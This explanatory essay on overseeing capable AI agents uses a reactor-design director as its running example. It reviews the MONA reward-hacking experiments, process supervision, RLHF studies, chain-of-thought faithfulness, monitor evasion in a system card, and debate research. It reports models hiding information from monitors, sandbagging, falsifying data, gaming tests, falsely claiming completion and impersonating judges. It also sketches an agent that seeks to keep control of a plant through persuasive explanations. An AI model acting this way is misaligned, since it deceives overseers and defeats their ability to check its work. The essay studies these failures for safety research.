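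The proposal also makes the stand-in harder to train. Developers would train it on ratings the director has given, but she has never rated a plan after learning the new concept, so the stand-in has to guess how a better-informed version of her would judge. Christiano had a related worry that very long reflection might change a person's priorities, so he preferred to ask what she would say after a few hours. That is enough time to learn about xenon, but not to complete a doctorate in reactor physics. Rewarding the agent for being understood could also teach it to write explanations that only feel clear.

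### Pride and honesty

Byrnes's analogy with people who stay honest out of pride has the same structure. In his example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into believing that Alex is honest, and Hugh would be impressed. But while Alex is still considering the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so he tends to drop the plan. Byrnes hypothesizes that this comes from a part of the brain's reward system that he calls Approval Reward.

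If Byrnes is right, a capable mind can have a built-in judge that rejects plans to manipulate the real one. This bears on the agent's honesty but helps much less with the problem of missing knowledge. He says the admired person could be Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom could assess an idea in string theory. An agent with an imagined director might refuse to deceive the real one and still not know how she should rate a rod pattern.

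A commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what is good, since a fictional judge gives no feedback. Byrnes did not claim to have solved this. He wrote that his post "contains no plan for technical AGI alignment (or anything else)" and that he was trying to find one or prove that none exists.

### The MONA experiments

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned approval in advance into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which they tested at Google DeepMind. The optimisation is myopic because it ignores later rewards, but the overseer considers future consequences when giving approval.

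MONA targets multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour the designers wouldn't want, and it is multi-step when it takes at least two actions that achieve little separately, such as omitting a sensor and then overheating the core. The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same scores at each step and differed only in whether rewards from later steps counted towards earlier ones.

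In the programming environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had begun to write the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned lower scores in training but did better on good tests that the team had held back.

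In the loan environment, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA scored about 0.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher, although the monitor for mentions of nationality found almost none.

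The model had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably when her income was $61,468 and her expenses were $61,113. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that she had very little money to spare. Swapping nationalities across the data sharply reduced the score of the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning but did not affect the score of the model trained with MONA.

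The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score by pushing both in. In the published data, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning ended up cheating 91.5% of the time and doing the intended task 7.7% of the time. With MONA, they never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. An agent that always cheated at the start of MONA training also learned to stop.

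These results show that the mechanism works in settings designed to contain a multi-step trick, but they are weaker evidence about how often such tricks arise elsewhere. The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a program that already contained the right solution, and no reactor director has such a program. With noisier approval, the agent had to look several steps ahead to do the task well, though at some horizons it still performed well without cheating. The team also built an auction game in which two agents could have colluded, but ordinary reinforcement learning never settled into collusion, so the game showed no advantage for MONA.

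### How the overseer forms her approval

MONA stops protecting against this kind of behavior if approval depends on results. In one version of the loan experiment, a separate, fixed model decided each loan from the agent's summary, and its score served as the approval. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the applicant's nationality influenced the fixed model's decisions without that model detecting it.

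Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe. Applied to the reactor, they look like this:

| How the director arrives at her rating | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the project herself after this action | She may misjudge the action, and she rejects any plan she couldn't complete |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | She may misjudge the action |
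| She asks expert forecasters or a prediction market | They may foresee a trick, expect it to succeed and rate it highly without telling her |
| She finishes the project herself in a simulator and scores the result | The agent may steer her into completing a trick unknowingly |
| The agent finishes the project in a simulator and she scores the result | Any trick that works in the simulator pays |
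| The agent builds the reactor and she scores the result | Any trick that works in reality pays |

The two language-model experiments used predictions of how useful an action would be, which, according to the paper, will probably often be the right choice. If the director runs the agent's designs in its simulator and rewards the best results, which will be tempting, the agent can again exploit whatever the simulator leaves out.

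She can also let the agent explain an action before she rates it. According to the paper, this doesn't undermine the reason for using MONA, but it can make single-step reward hacking more likely. The explanation gives the agent another way to win approval for a bad action, and the agent can benefit without taking any later step.

### What MONA gives up and leaves unsolved

A MONA agent will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one that optimises the whole sequence of actions. The paper's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would have rated the move poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it.

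How much performance the agent loses depends on the overseer's foresight. The paper proves that MONA finds the best possible behaviour if her approval correctly values every action. If she can only estimate how well an expert would do after each action, the agent still does at least as well as the expert by the same measure. At each step, it chooses the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, and repeating this can make it do better than the expert.

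MONA does nothing to discourage hacks that take a single step, such as writing code in the programming environment that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The team advises making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate. The single-step limitation is serious for the reactor. If submitting a complete core design counts as one step, the agent's search through 1,000 designs happens inside that step, and the winner is as likely as before to have a flaw the director can't see. She would have to break the design work into decisions she can judge, which may be impossible for an irregular pattern that works only as a whole.

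MONA also removes only the reward for setting up a later trick. An agent might still find such a trick by chance, or pursue one because of motives it acquired elsewhere in training. It can still earn reward by making the overseer think well of its current action.

The team didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose failures people could usually detect and fix. It advised more monitoring first, but warned against using a monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, since the agent may learn to evade the monitor.

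### Later tests and criticism

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect approval with a learned one, as a real project would have to. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour and of cheating, and the difference between the two estimates was the reward. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

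This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe because, as Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. His runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original, and he ran most configurations only once. He checked the original 91.5% and 0% figures against DeepMind's released data but did not repeat its full training, so those figures still lack an independent large-scale replication. The pilot does show how quickly usefulness can disappear when a rough stand-in replaces a perfect overseer, though longer training might restore the usefulness or bring back the cheating.

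In an online discussion of MONA, one critic questioned when a company would use it. The critic argued that developers who can see long-term optimisation causing trouble can fix it directly, while those who can't see it need a strong argument for accepting a less capable system. The critic guessed that the AI systems companies use to speed up safety research mostly won't have such hidden problems, and would spend the effort elsewhere. Another participant replied that MONA would help when developers keep patching individual failures without noticing that they share a cause. An experiment in a realistic setting could show them that one change prevents many failures with little downside. The reactor is a better case for MONA than most software, because by the time a failure is visible it may be too late to fix the design.

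### Rewarding the steps of an argument

Developers can also judge an agent's reasoning before the outcome is known. A language model often writes out its working before it answers, and training can reward the final answer (outcome supervision) or the individual steps (process supervision). Suppose the director's agent is calculating the hottest temperature in the core. It doubles one number by mistake, later halves another, and still gets the right answer. The agent would earn full marks under outcome supervision, but process supervision would mark both steps as wrong. This would matter for the next core, where the mistakes might not cancel out.

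Usually a second model scores the steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the reward for step zₜ on problem x as

rₜ = log q(zₜ is correct | x, z₁, …, zₜ),

where q is the scoring model's estimate of the probability that the step is correct, given the problem and the steps so far.

The best-known evidence for process supervision comes from mathematics. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a step scorer on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps, and an answer scorer on final answers. When each scorer chose among 1,860 attempts at each problem, the step scorer picked a correct solution 78% of the time and the answer scorer 72%. The researchers used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the solver, so the solver had no chance to learn the scorers' weaknesses.

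The textbook warns that when developers train a model on step scores, the scorer may reward steps that look plausible, so the model sounds correct while becoming less reliable. *VeriGate* (2026) also calls it problematic to use these scorers naively as the main source of reward. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares the two kinds of reward in small models, notes that process feedback encourages more faithful reasoning but can produce needlessly long chains of steps.

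The choice of formula can contribute to such problems. If the reward for each step is q itself, ten steps that each score 0.9 add up to 9 points and twenty add up to 18, so the model can raise its total by padding. If the reward is the logarithm of q, each such step lowers the total by about 0.1 points, so the model gains by leaving steps out, possibly including ones a reader needs.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tests a stricter combination, in which a correct answer earns a reward only if every step also passes a check. The temperature calculation with cancelling mistakes would then earn no reward. This method requires a reliable check for every step, which is much easier to provide for arithmetic than for a claim about how metal swells.

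Process supervision alone doesn't give the same protection as approval in advance. In the MONA experiments, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning also received scores at each step, but they still learned to write trivial tests and hide nationalities because their earlier steps were also rewarded for the final result. Some methods score a step by how often it leads to a correct final answer. A step can then earn a high score without anyone understanding why it helps, as the rod pattern did in the simulator.

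## How an explanation can convince and still be wrong

Once the director requires an explanation, the agent needs her to accept both the plan and the explanation. In the 2019 exchange about Christiano's work, one participant described an agent that has a bad goal but could get both accepted. It searches all possible plans for the one that best serves its goal while still looking good to the overseer when paired with some normal explanation, then submits the plan and explanation together.

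Suppose the director's agent has acquired the goal of staying in charge of the plant. It has thousands of core designs, including a few that only its own software can control. It picks one of these and explains, truthfully, that automatic control reacts faster than people do when one side of the core heats up. This plan doesn't confuse the director, because she gives low scores to plans that do, and the search has already thrown them out.

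The participant thought such an agent would be very unsafe if it was much more powerful than its overseer, but wasn't sure what would happen if the overseer was more powerful. The participant offered lobbying and spy films as comparisons. The commenter who proposed the explanation rule replied that a lobbyist knows more than the politician and has more time to think, whereas Christiano's strengthened overseer should see everything the agent sees and have more computing power. The participant accepted this and said the worry came mostly from having no argument for why the results would be good.

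Researchers can build a mild version of this agent on purpose. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a language model that exploits biases in the system that scores it and conceals this. Other researchers can use it to test methods of detecting hidden aims.

### Whether more training would remove the bad goal

The commenter's second reply was that the overseer would prefer the plans of an agent that cared a little more about looking good and a little less about the bad goal. That agent would earn more reward, so training would move towards it. If training continued long enough, it should end with an agent that doesn't pursue the bad goal at all.

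The other participant agreed in theory but answered that reinforcement learning gives no such guarantee in practice, because it doesn't reliably find the best possible agent. For example, suppose the director's favorite plan scores 10 and the best plan that also serves the bad goal scores 7. Dropping the goal then gains the agent three points, so training can push it to do that. If a better search finds a plan that serves the bad goal and scores 9.99, dropping the goal gains almost nothing, and if the scores tie, it gains nothing. The more capable the agent is, the more often it can find a plan that ties.

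Even complete success might not make the explanations trustworthy. The commenter thought that optimising too hard for looking good would reliably make the overseer's evaluation fail, for example through bugs in her software or cases too unlike any she had judged before. An agent that wanted only approval would not want to harm anyone, but it could still submit a convincing explanation of a dangerous core.

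In a later discussion, some researchers wanted to avoid the problem by not building AI systems that search for high-scoring plans. The reply was that this might be fine if planning turns out to be unnecessary, or if other people can be persuaded not to build such systems either. Otherwise, somebody has to find a safe way to get the benefits of planning. The director's firm wants its agent because it can search through more cores than people can.

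### Four faults in an explanation

An explanation can be accurate and still omit a hazard. In one of the agent's simulations, a loose bolt lodged in a narrow gap between rods and blocked the water. The agent's report describes the gaps accurately but doesn't mention the bolt. If mentioning the bolt gains one point for information and loses four for approval, training with the combined reward that Saunders analysed favours leaving it out.

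An agent can also give a sincere explanation that is wrong. The agent writes that the metal around the fuel will last ten years, and everything it has learned supports this. But its simulator is based on the assumption that the metal swells evenly, which is false in a core with uneven spacing.

Some explanations describe reasoning that didn't produce the action. For example, the agent may choose the spacing with the highest simulator score, work out the physics afterwards, and then write that it chose the spacing to even out the neutrons. If the physics is correct, the core is no worse for this. But the director will also use the explanation to predict what the agent does next. If she asks for a slightly larger core, she will expect the agent to use the same principle to space it, when it will actually run another search.

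Finally, an explanation can reach the director because it is persuasive. The agent drafts 500 explanations, predicts her reaction to each and submits the one most likely to get her signature. Training can have the same effect if her approval of thousands of earlier reports has taught the agent which comparisons reassure her. Just as the search through 1,000 designs favoured flaws she couldn't see, a search through explanations favours errors she can't see. The agent needn't know that the explanation it submits contains an error.

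### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. People's ratings have known biases. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made answers more agreeable but less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model excessively flattering.

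Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training also makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model read a story of several thousand words, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people and gave them the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The researchers used 250 questions per task and compared models from before and after training.

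| Task | How training scored the answers | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Reward model based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised people's approval rate for the answers by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more often correct. In the first setting, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers after training, which is worse than random guessing.

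The untrained model's arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which showed that they were unreliable. After training, it produced consistent arguments with more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics and quotations. Its incorrect programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and a program could pass all three to five of these and still be wrong. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't being lazy.

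*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, weakened this evidence a good deal. They checked the original code and found that the reward models for the story task never received the story, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The model being trained received a story cut so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it, which gave it little chance of learning to answer correctly.

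Chandna and colleagues repeated the setting with general preferences, using a newer model that wrote out its reasoning, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or the training in the other two settings, one of which, the program task, had milder problems of the same kind. They accept that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how strongly ordinary training has that effect. The original team told them it had left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators often lack it too.

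The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to what happens when developers train a model properly. When the reward model and the model being trained both had the story, training for approval taught the model to answer correctly. But the faulty version of the experiment is more relevant to the director, because she scores arguments about a core whose physics she can't check, much as the reward model scored arguments about a story it hadn't been given.

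### Whether stated reasoning is the real reasoning

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. If this text shows what produced the answer, the director could compare it with the agent's report and find out whether the agent invented the physics in its report afterwards.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They asked a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model changed its answer to C, the hint had probably caused the change, so they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average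 when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The team also trained models in settings where a planted clue pointed to a wrong answer that earned full reward. The models learned to use the clue more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

An agent can give a false account of its reasoning without meaning to deceive. In 2025 another Anthropic team traced how a smaller Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that it ended in 5. When the team asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. It had learned that explanation from people's explanations of addition, separately from the method it used.

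Written reasoning can still be useful despite these results. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but METR found later in 2025 that when using a hint took complicated reasoning, models nearly always revealed that they had used it. Designing a reactor core should take a lot of written reasoning, so the director is in a better position than the hint experiments suggest, as long as her agent can't do that reasoning without writing it down.

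That condition may be weakening. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers signed a paper that called reading a model's reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the new model's reasoning contains substantially less incriminating information.

OpenAI measured this by comparing how much misbehaviour three kinds of monitor detected. One read only the model's reasoning, one saw only its actions, and one saw both. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the finding that even the monitor that saw both was significantly less effective than it had been for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most output lengths.

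Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was reading it, and this occasionally let it escape detection. When researchers told it to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. It was also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its reasoning contained, and Forkast gives their scores as 60.9% and 16.1%. Astra could complete many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning, which leaves a monitor with only its actions to check. OpenAI doesn't know why this control increased during training, but is fairly confident that directly rewarding or punishing the reasoning wasn't the cause.

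OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which the company told Astra to evade the monitors. OpenAI saw no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning inside innocent text. Astra also seems to behave better than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 tasks taken from its staff's use of coding agents, its monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that difference could be due to missed actions, because Astra is harder to monitor.

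Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI systems for deception, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra a simulated research task in which they could falsify data. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000, but Astra sometimes repeated the false claims when a person asked follow-up questions. Astra's reasoning also included the possibility that it was in a test in 41 to 51% of samples, depending on the setting, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

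The UK's AI Security Institute simulated difficult cybersecurity tasks and examined a subset of runs likely to tempt Astra outside the permitted targets. Astra considered the limits of the task in its reasoning in all of these runs, yet it often broke them. So if the director's agent writes "we must stay below 600 degrees", she learns only that it knows about the limit. She can check whether the limit influenced the design by looking at the calculated temperatures.

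### Readers who accept wrong explanations

People sometimes respond to the presence of a reason more than to its content. In a 1978 study, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people queuing for a photocopier to let them go first. With five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to the bare request and 93% agreed if the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. With 20 pages, 24% agreed with or without that addition, and 42% agreed when given a real reason. This suggests that people consider reasons more carefully when more is at stake, which is encouraging for consequential actions. But an AI agent's explanation of a reactor won't be that empty, so even a careful reader may miss its errors.

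In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and to answer questions from a law school entrance exam, with help from an AI assistant that was about as accurate as they were. Some people saw only the assistant's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanations made people more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the person and the assistant more accurate together.

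Explanations can also help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), 731 people solved mazes with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard but the explanation let people check the route quickly, they followed bad advice less often. When checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze, it didn't help much.

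The two results are largely consistent, because a person can check whether a line drawn through a maze crosses a wall but can't tell from highlighted words in a beer review whether the verdict is right. The director can also check a prediction that the rods will vibrate 20 to 30 times a second, by having someone measure them. The statement that uneven spacing evens out the neutrons is harder to check, at least for a civil engineer.

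AI systems are also becoming very good at persuading people. In a 2025 study of political arguments with nearly 77,000 participants, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made language models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues, reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

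Persuading someone to donate is very different from persuading an engineer to accept a false safety argument, because the engineer can ask for a measurement. But the result matters if the director plans to have a human expert argue against the agent and then decide whether to sign based on who is more convincing, since the agent might win that argument even if the core is bad.

### Honest agents and misleading safety assessments

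*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's explanation can be convincing and wrong even when the agent doesn't mean to deceive, although most of the worry about explanations concerns agents that do. The paper, from a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which AI companies use agents to do safety research. The agents and their human colleagues produce an overall estimate of how likely it is that the next, more capable agent is secretly pursuing its own aims. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys that agent, which then helps to assess its successor.

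Some of the work is easy to check, such as whether a program runs. Other parts have no clear standard, such as judging how much an experiment on a small, harmless model reveals about a large, dangerous one. People's judgement on these parts errs in a consistent direction. If developers train agents on human answers to such questions, the agents learn the same errors, and human reviewers won't notice them.

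Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in research done by AI agents to be harder to find than errors in research done by people. Training agents on reviewers' approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are worst at noticing. Agents also make mistakes that no human colleague would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can produce far more work than people have time to read, and some of their arguments may use concepts that people don't have.

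The mistakes may also be shared. Suppose the director is undecided about her core, so she puts the chance that it is unsafe at one half. The agent then gives her ten favourable studies. A safe core would pass every study, while an unsafe core would pass each one with a chance of one half. If the studies are independent, the chance that the core is unsafe falls to

1 / (1 + 2¹⁰) ≈ 0.1%.

But all ten studies use the same simulator. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it leaves out the effect that would make this core dangerous, in which case even an unsafe core passes everything. An unsafe core then passes all ten studies with a chance of

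0.1 + 0.9 × (½)¹⁰ ≈ 0.101,

and the chance that her core is unsafe is 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9%. That is some ninety times higher, although every study correctly reports what the simulator did. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example of ten papers that share an unnoticed assumption about how AI agents work. They point out that agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions.

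The team cites the developers' own evaluations as evidence that current models already produce misleading reports. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The tasks are deliberately extreme, and the team concedes that many errors of this sort are still fairly easy to catch.

The team argues that a mistake about AI safety is more dangerous than a mistake in physics, because a company that wrongly declares an AI system safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error. This answers the objection that human science is full of errors too and has done well anyway. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Physics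 was wrong about the aether for decades, and this did no harm.

Researchers could look for such mistakes without waiting for a disaster. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people have solved since the agents' training data ended, then comparing the agents' conclusions with the known answers. This would measure how often the agents mislead. They argue that misleading assessments could happen, but they don't estimate how often. Even a good score on solved problems would leave some doubt about problems that nobody has solved.

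The director can measure heat, vibration and wear, but some of her questions also lack a clear standard for judging the answers. After the trial with heated rods, somebody would still have to judge what eight months of results in hot water imply about ten years of radiation.

### What a better-informed overseer would catch

If Christiano's informed oversight worked, the director would learn about the loose bolt, because the agent knows about it. She would also learn that the agent had picked the pattern by its score and worked out the physics later. And she could recognise the agent with the bad goal, because its reason for preferring cores that only it can control would be part of what it knows. The participant who described that agent hoped for roughly this, that with informed oversight there might be an argument that an overseer could tell if training had produced an agent with aims of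 its own.

She would still not find out that the metal swells unevenly, since the agent doesn't know it either. She would need a measurement, or someone who knows something the agent doesn't. A metallurgist who had examined old fuel rods might recognise the problem at once, even with a much poorer understanding of the plan than the agent's.

Some errors that survive because they are persuasive can be detected. If the agent knew that a sentence was false and kept it because the director liked it, informed oversight would expose this. But if thousands of rounds of training favoured a reassuring way of describing vibration, the agent may hold no record that the description is wrong, in which case inspecting its internal state wouldn't reveal the error.

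A reactor physicist would catch more of these errors than the director, but if the firm trained the agent on the physicist's approval, the errors left in its reports would increasingly be the ones that physicists miss. It would be safer to keep some experts out of training and show them the reports only when a real decision is due, so that the agent has had no practice at convincing them.

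## Critics, debates, proofs and tests as checks on an explanation

An overseer also needs hints about what is wrong with a plan, and the agent proposing the plan has little reason to give them. In the 2019 exchange, Christiano said that developers could have a second agent argue against the first, but that whether this works is still an open question. The director would hear one agent explain why the rod pattern is safe and another explain why it isn't, and she would have to decide which is right even though she isn't a reactor physicist.

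### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two agents take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action. After a fixed number of turns, a person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Developers train a model by making it debate copies of itself and rewarding whichever copy wins.

Suppose the director's agent claims that the core stays cool for 40 minutes after both pumps stop. The critic objects that the calculation assumes a valve stays open. The agent answers that the valve opens by itself when the power fails, and the critic replies that the valve on the order list closes instead. The director can settle the dispute by phoning the manufacturer, without following the rest of the cooling calculation.

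Debate can in principle handle arguments that are far too long to read. Suppose the claim that the core is safe depends on two smaller claims, each of those depends on two more, and so on for 60 levels. The bottom level contains about a billion billion claims (2⁶⁰). At each level the critic picks the claim it thinks is false, so the debate follows a single path of 60 choices and the director checks only the one claim at the end.

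Irving and colleagues expressed this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge with limited time who hears only one side can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof short enough to check. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

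*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a debate the judge has to read. If a circuit with s components could compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion components. The result assumes that the judge evaluates those bits correctly.

The 2018 team also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

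A debate can give the director the right verdict without giving her any understanding of the reactor. In an online discussion, one critic of debate imagined an inventor showing a box that supposedly produces electricity forever to a company boss who has never heard of the conservation of energy. A defender replied that the debaters could narrow their dispute to an experiment whose result the boss can see for himself. The critic doubted that anyone could reduce a general law to a practical number of experiments without using concepts the boss lacks. The defender expected that a judge could follow those concepts with enough time and explanation, as long as developers kept the gap between judge and debaters fairly small.

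The defender also conceded that debate wouldn't help if the inventor sincerely believed in the box and nobody knew where his mistake was. Debate is meant to bring out the best answer the AI system knows. If neither debater knows that the metal around the fuel swells unevenly, the director won't learn it from the debate.

### Judges who know less than the debaters

Most early experiments created a gap in knowledge by hiding a text from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges saw only the arguments and quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, and 60% of the time when they had only the question.

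Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. The director is in a similar position when she has only her agent's explanation. Judges do worse with one adviser than with two opposed debaters, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), and when the advisers were people, many errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

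But a debater who can quote a story hidden from the judge can help just by supplying missing information. The director already has every drawing and simulation file, and she has trouble interpreting them. When a team at Google DeepMind gave judges the whole problem in 2024, debate helped much less consistently.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked a weaker language model to judge whether a stronger model's solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle was correct. Sometimes a critic also told the judge whether it agreed with the solution and why. The critic clearly helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, it made no measurable difference.

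The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking after receiving a critique. The team acknowledges that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing, so a director short of money could stop after the first critique.

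She could also test her critic beforehand. If the firm gives it 100 old core designs, half of them with known faults, she can compare its findings with her specialist's and see whether the specialist looked up the critic's claims or merely repeated them. Criticism she can check in a valve's catalogue entry is more useful to her than criticism that the neutron calculation is unreliable, even if both are right.

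Two studies from October 2026 tested people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about scientific developments that few of them knew much about. About half began with a false belief. Debate raised the accuracy of individual judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made little difference. This is a real improvement, but 57.6% isn't much better than chance on a question with two possible answers. Each debater had only three turns of up to 100 words, and a longer exchange might do more.

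Carro and colleagues also tried groups of judges, and a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion could do harm, because in groups of similar language models, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one. So if the director appoints a panel of experts, she should collect their verdicts before they talk to each other.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested debate on detective stories with known culprits. In some debates they rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, logical fallacies or length, or to exploit people's tendency to stick with the first thing they hear. Across 369 participants, the rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not the side was right. The study was too small to show which of the four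 styles worked.

The researchers kept only those rewritten debates that shifted at least one of six language models towards the rewritten side. The 8.6 points therefore reflect manipulations selected because they worked, and random jargon would probably have less effect. But training an agent to win debates involves a similar selection.

### Training an agent against a critic

Developers can also use a critic during training, when the agent has many chances to learn its judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

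Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the answers got worse. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, almost every answer contained them. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

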